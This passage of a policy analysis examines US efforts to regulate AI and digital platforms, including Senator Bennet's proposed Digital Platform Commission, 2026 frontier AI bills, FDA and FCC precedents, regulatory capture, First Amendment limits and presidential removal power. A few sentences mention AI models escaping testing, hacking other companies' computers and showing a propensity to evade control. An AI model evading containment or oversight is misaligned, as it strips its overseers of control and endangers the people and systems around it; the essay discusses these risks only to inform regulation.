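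The law may also treat AI differently. Section 230 protects companies only for information that someone else provides, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider. A chatbot's developer arguably helps create every sentence the chatbot writes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, when he distinguished software that writes something new from software that selects among other people's posts. In a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot, the company Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of speech instead of Section 230. The judge let most of the case go forward in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle the following January. People harmed by a chatbot may therefore get into court much sooner than people harmed by Instagram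 did, and AI companies may have somewhat less freedom than the platforms had at the same age.

Some of the risks of AI, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, have no close parallel in social media. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August 2026 for rules on containing models during testing. He did so after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The harms of social media built up over years, and a government that noticed late could still do something about them. That might not be possible after a successful attack on a power grid, or once developers could no longer control a model. For these risks, the history of social media is a weak guide to what will go wrong, although it may still be a good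 guide to how slowly Congress reacts.

Bennet's 2023 list of requirements covers these risks only in part. He wanted risk assessments to start while a system was still in development, which matters because a model can escape a test before any customer uses it. Outside auditors would examine developers' information security and safety culture, and would test models for dangerous capabilities and a "propensity" to cause harm. They would therefore look for both skill at hacking, which is a capability, and a tendency to evade control, which is a propensity.

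But Bennet did not say what would happen when a model failed. His list includes no power to stop a release, no duty to report incidents and no standard for containment. Most of its other items address deception and surveillance. His September 2026 proposal fills the largest gap by adding a power to pause a release.

### Different lessons from the same history

Politicians of both parties have adopted Bennet's comparison, usually as an admission of failure. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a May 2023 hearing that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," according to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, "We failed on social media (and still are)." Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor that trusting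 social media companies had been a mistake that helped "destroy a generation of kids". Semafor's writer observed that politicians agree on this far more than researchers do.

Those are statements of regret more than arguments. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made a fuller case in *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). They attributed the platforms' harms to advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly, and argued that AI could develop all five. Their comparison is the most useful because a reader can check it product by product. Lock-in, for example, looks likely for an assistant that remembers years of a person's life, while virality matters less when the conversation is private. *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also focuses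 on harms like those of social media. It stresses extremely addictive feeds and agreeable chatbots that crowd out human company, and leaves aside bioweapons and cyberattacks.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from this history. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he credited the light regulation of the 1990s, including Section 230, with making American internet companies world leaders while Europe's fell behind. On this view, a commission created in 2004 might have prevented some harm to teenagers, but it would also have kept many products that people value from being developed.

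There is evidence that rules can have this effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the General Data Protection Regulation, a broad EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, drove about a third of existing apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. That law applied to small developers as well as large ones, whereas Bennet's original bill concentrated on the largest platforms. Thierer's argument is therefore stronger against broad rules than against rules for a few companies that can afford to comply. It also has little bearing on catastrophic risk, where waiting to regulate could do much more harm than losing new apps.

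Another critic, Londono (2026), accepts federal regulation but thinks Congress's mistake was leaving matters to the states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the patchwork of state rules for earlier digital technologies proved costly and self-defeating, so a federal AI law must override state ones. Alvarez has a good answer. She writes that technology companies complained about the patchwork in privacy law but were often the first to oppose the federal bills that would have replaced it.

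Amy Orben, whose research found only small associations between technology use and teenagers' well-being, offers a reason for caution about applying the lesson of social media to AI. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she described how similar alarms greeted radio, television and then social media. Each time, politicians turned to scientists, who started almost from scratch and had few answers before the next technology arrived. This history weakens any confident claim that AI companions will harm children. But it also supports Bennet on timing, because if research always comes late, a government that waits for proof will also act late.

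### What Congress has done about AI

Congress came close to doing the opposite of what Bennet wants. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the chamber's budget rules. He then agreed on a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who backed out because she thought it would let technology companies keep exploiting children. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

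The vote looks like a rare case of Congress applying the lesson of social media. Blackburn opposed the moratorium because she thought Congress should not block state laws until it had passed KOSA and a federal privacy law. But Alvarez, who also opposed the moratorium, warns against reading too much into the margin. She says the measure failed because it was vaguely drafted and had been contorted to fit into a budget bill, and that many senators would still accept preemption in another form.

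The White House soon tried again without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the one Trump signed in December 2025 pressured states instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue them, told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which helps explain why Bennet objected so sharply.

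In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months then began to take them seriously, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. The first large bill that followed, a House draft called the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but still worse than nothing because it would override so much state law.

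Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, tried a narrower version in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill but had published no text. It would create a duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models,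 according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

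| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator orders them |

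None of the three bills had become law by December 4, 2026. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three, so dropping preemption may have reduced Republican support. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

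Colorado's other senator, John Hickenlooper, shares Bennet's impatience. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), he told the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader that the chamber "is acting too slowly". He suggested a select committee on AI, which would build expertise inside Congress instead of in an agency. Senate Democrats have not agreed on an approach, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

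So Congress is repeating part of the pattern. It has paid attention to AI far earlier than it did to social media, and Facebook faced nothing like these bills when it was four years old. But four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had still passed no law on the safety of frontier models. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and the Trump administration now in effect requires approval before the release of advanced models. The White House has also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. AI is therefore more regulated than social media was, although a president can drop his own policy much more easily than an act of Congress.

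That is also the main difference between the three bills and Bennet's plan. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and under the 2025 executive order the same department was drawing up the list of state laws to target. Bennet's commission would be more independent of the White House and would also oversee social platforms. But the Commerce Department has a head start because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the government. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also share one of Bennet's central aims. Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bennet appears to have taken no public position on any of the three bills.

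## Would an expert agency do better than Congress passing laws one at a time?

In May 2023 Bennet told Axios that "we will all be dead before Congress does a good job" of regulating technology. He added that Americans would still be talking through paper cups joined by string if Congress had tried to do the work of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### The case against one law at a time

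Bennet complains that Congress is slow. In their January 2024 letter to Schumer, he and his colleagues also argued that separate laws on privacy, competition and online safety would leave gaps between them for very rich companies to exploit. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), the advocacy group's answers to critics, argues that lawsuits by the FTC and the Justice Department are a poor way to fill those gaps because an antitrust case takes years and binds only the companies in court, while a rule binds every platform.

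COPPA, the children's privacy law, is a fair test of this argument because Congress left many of its details to the FTC. The FTC rewrote its rules in 2013 to cover photos, location data and tracking across websites, and updated them again in 2025, both times without needing a new law. But it could not extend the protection to teenagers, because Congress had written the age limit into the statute.

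Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, faced the same limit. Speaking alongside Bennet and Welch in 2023, he recalled using "a statute written in 1934 when television didn't even exist", according to TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules under Wheeler, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. His successor repealed them, the next chair restored them, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down because it read the statute differently.

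Wheeler offered his experience as a reason to create a new agency with a modern statute. It also shows that an agency can move faster than Congress only within the limits of its statute. Bennet is right that Congress can't write every rule, but Congress still has to keep the statute up to date. Prem Trivedi, a partly sympathetic critic, said in New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025) that even with a strong digital commission, Congress would still need to clarify the FTC's powers over privacy and cybersecurity.

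### What the 2023 bill would create

Under the Digital Platform Commission Act, the president would appoint five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could own stock in the companies they regulate. The budget would rise from $100 million in the first year to $500 million in the fifth.

The Commission would have authority over most digital platforms, except small businesses and news organizations. It could regulate more strictly those it designated "systemically important", meaning large platforms with nationwide effects and a lot of activity among their users. The bill leaves the Commission to decide, within six months of having three commissioners in office, whether to write rules for these platforms on audits, risk assessments, and other subjects such as moving data between services.

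An 18-member Code Council would draft codes of conduct and technical standards. It would have six members from the platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. Lenhart and Ramzanali's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal by Wheeler and two co-authors, in which industry helps write the codes and a regulator enforces them.

This process would take between seven and fifteen months before formal rulemaking starts. The Council would have to take 180 to 360 days before voting on a proposal, and the Commission would then collect comments for 45 to 90 days. The Commission could skip the Council and write rules directly, but federal rulemaking often takes years anyway. Supporters of stronger agencies are aware of this problem. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), a concept paper developed with support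 from Georgetown University, describes the administrative state as "struggling to counter the harms" of the present.

In 2023, Bennet and Welch made an important change for AI by expanding the definition of a platform to include services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which is a fair description of a chatbot.

### A companion chatbot under the bill

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot that is popular with 14-year-olds and pleads with them not to log off. The Commission would first have to show that the app is a digital platform. The new wording about generated content suggests that it is, but the bill defines a platform as an intermediary between one user and another "and" between users and a seller or the service itself. A company whose customers talk only to its software could argue that it meets just one of those conditions. Bennet's staff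 evidently did not intend to require both, since the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) has "or" in the same place.

If the app counts as a platform, the Commission could apply its age-appropriate design code. The bill requires the Commission to establish this code within six months of having three commissioners, and lets it choose which companies the code covers. The code must list prohibited design features, which could include pleading with a child to stay. The Commission would also have to start developing standards for checking users' ages.

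If the company broke the code, the Commission could order it to stop and to compensate the children it had harmed. Parents and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. A company that knowingly broke the rules would also face civil penalties. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, and the penalties could reach 15 percent of the company's annual worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $200 million, the maximum would be $30 million.

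The 2023 bill's stricter tier would probably not cover a separate app in which each teenager talks privately to a chatbot, even if it had tens of millions of users. A platform qualifies for that tier, as systemically important, only if it has "significant engagement among users", such as groups or shared posts. Snapchat has plenty of that, so the Commission could require audits of My AI, the chatbot inside it. The Commission could forbid particular features of the separate app but might have no power to order an audit to find others it had not thought of. The bill also would not require companies to get permission before releasing a chatbot.

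### The FDA and other precedents

Bennet and his co-signers told Schumer that Congress established the FDA in 1906, after revelations about unsafe factories. The FDA traces its origins to that year, but the 1906 law did not create an agency like today's. It banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs, left enforcement to a chemistry bureau in the Agriculture Department, and did not require companies to get approval before selling a new medicine.

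In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the medicine only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. It also required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

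The agency Bennet uses as a model got its main powers through the sort of reactive lawmaking he wants to end. It took Congress 56 years and at least two disasters to grant them. This badly weakens the idea that creating an agency frees Congress from having to legislate after things go wrong.

But the same history supports Bennet on expertise. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Congress had given the FDA the power to do this in 1938, and Kelsey had the expertise to use it. The case for an AI agency therefore depends heavily on the powers it starts with. The 2023 bill was closer to the 1906 law, but Bennet's September 2026 proposal includes a power to pause releases, which is closer to what Congress gave the FDA in 1938.

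The letter's other examples are the FCC, created in 1934, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), created in 1958. Neither was Congress's first attempt to regulate the industry. The FCC replaced a radio commission created in 1927, and the federal government had regulated aviation since 1926. Congress created the FAA two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

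Bennet and Welch also call all three "independent agencies", which is misleading. The FDA and the FAA belong to cabinet departments, and the president can dismiss the head of either.

### Failed regulators, capture and money

Thomas Lenard, an economist at the think tank Technology Policy Institute, argues that past regulatory agencies did harm. In RealClearPolicy's *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake*, he writes that the Interstate Commerce Commission nearly bankrupted the railroads by making them keep unprofitable services, the Civil Aeronautics Board kept air fares high, and the FCC delayed mobile phones by years. He expects a digital regulator to do worse because platforms change faster than railroads, and he thinks the United States would lose its lead in technology as a result.

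Two of Lenard's three examples are agencies that controlled prices and competition, and Bennet's bill has no price controls or licenses to enter the market. That difference mattered in aviation, where Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying became cheaper and safer. Lenard has a stronger objection to the bill's breadth. The bill covers competition, consumer protection, algorithms and the "marketplace of ideas", and it does not require the Commission to compare a rule's costs with its benefits. Its main safeguard is an outside panel, appointed after five years, which would recommend whether the Commission should continue.

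Mike Masnick predicts that an expert agency would succumb to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In Techdirt's *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies*, he points to telecom companies' influence over the FCC. The FAA is a more alarming example. It let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

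Bennet's bill would allow some of this influence. Platforms would hold a third of the seats on the Code Council, and one of their representatives would always be chair or vice chair. But the Council could only make recommendations, and its meetings and evidence would be public. Companies would also lobby Congress over any law it tried to pass instead, and they have done so successfully. Industry can influence both Congress and an agency, but an agency at least has to give reasons that a court can review.

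The objection that the Commission would have too little money is harder to answer. Marshall Van Alstyne, who studies information systems at Boston University, said in TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms* that the industry would outmatch almost any government-funded body. The Commission's full annual budget of $500 million is less than Meta takes in on an average day. Most of the Commission's staff would also be on civil service terms, which makes it hard to hire people whom AI companies want.

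The bill would let the Commission demand the industry's data, so it would not need to match the industry's spending. Congress could also fund the Commission through fees on companies, as it partly funds the FDA, though an agency that depends on those fees may become reluctant to offend the companies that pay them. Van Alstyne would rather combine government oversight with making platforms transparent enough for rivals to report one another's misconduct. That could work for anticompetitive behavior but would do less about endless scrolling, since the rivals all use it.

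People who want a digital regulator have not solved these problems either. *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, 2025) describes workshops that George Washington University held in 2025, where former civil servants imagined an "FDA for AI". Participants assumed that the agency would be created, so the exercise could help with its design but could not show that it was needed. After supporters met the following February, *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) still listed capture, funding and changes of administration among the open questions.

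### Regulating speech

Masnick's main objection is constitutional. He argues that a platform's recommendations are opinions, so rules about them, unlike rules about drugs, are rules about speech. The FCC has more room to regulate broadcasters partly because they use scarce public airwaves.

The Supreme Court gave this view considerable support in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A state cannot override those choices just to get a better balance of views. Bennet's Commission would have trouble defending rules against "harmful" bias in recommendations, or rules meant to promote diverse opinions.

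An agency would have more freedom to regulate data collection or late-night notifications. The Supreme Court expressly left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, which may be the kind Bennet most dislikes. The law on chatbots is even less settled, because courts have not decided how far the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. For that reason, a ban on chatbots pleading with children to stay would probably face a court challenge.

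In 2022, Masnick was also "perplexed" that a Democratic senator would not consider how a Trump administration might abuse such a commission. His concern looks prescient. In September 2025 the chairman of the FCC, the agency Bennet took as his model, publicly threatened ABC's stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the network took Kimmel's show off the air for several days.

Public Knowledge argues that Congress should leave states and other federal agencies free to act, to protect against both inaction and abuse. This works better against inaction, because a state attorney general can bring a case that a federal agency has neglected but cannot stop a federal agency from bullying a company.

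A stronger reply is that presidents can already put pressure on AI companies without a new agency. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes how the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, until a federal court blocked the move. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. The department had published no standards for such an order. Bennet's Commission would at least have to take comments on its rules, give reasons and face appeals. But a hostile president would have the Commission in addition to these existing powers.

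### How independent could the Commission be?

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a congressional mandate against private parties, and that the president must control those who exercise that power. The same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of that institution's distinct history, which a new digital regulator would not have.

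Bennet's Commission would write binding rules, issue orders and sue companies, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. The 2023 bill doesn't limit their dismissal anyway. Fixed terms and seats for both parties would remain, but they are weak protection. Only two of the FTC's five seats are now filled, both by members of the president's party, according to the National Law Review. The ruling removes most of the advantage a commission would have had over the Commerce Department regulator in the 2026 AI bills.

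Congress still has some options, such as requiring more than a bare majority for an agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If Bennet's Commission needed four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. But the president could then paralyze it by dismissing the minority members, and even without dismissals it would move more slowly, which defeats much of Bennet's purpose.

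Another problem is that, since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), judges decide what an unclear statute means instead of generally accepting an agency's reasonable reading, although Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. A court would therefore decide whether a private chatbot is a "digital platform", and the Commission's technical knowledge might have little influence on the decision. Congress could settle that case by changing "and" to "or", but it would also have to anticipate the next product or amend the law again, and Bennet argues that Congress is bad at both.

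Public Knowledge acknowledged both difficulties in its 2025 report, even before Slaughter. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reports that the group still recommended an independent commission, arguing that a new agency with a new statute was better than extending an old one. Some participants in the workshop behind the report thought an ordinary executive agency might be more agile. The FDA and the FAA suggest that such an agency can build expertise without legal independence, though it has less protection from a president who wants a particular result.

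Wilf-Townsend would use government-supervised private auditors to put some distance between the president and the companies. He acknowledges the risk. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Bennet's 2023 bill would allow outside audits of the largest platforms' risk assessments, but it doesn't specify who would choose or pay the auditors.
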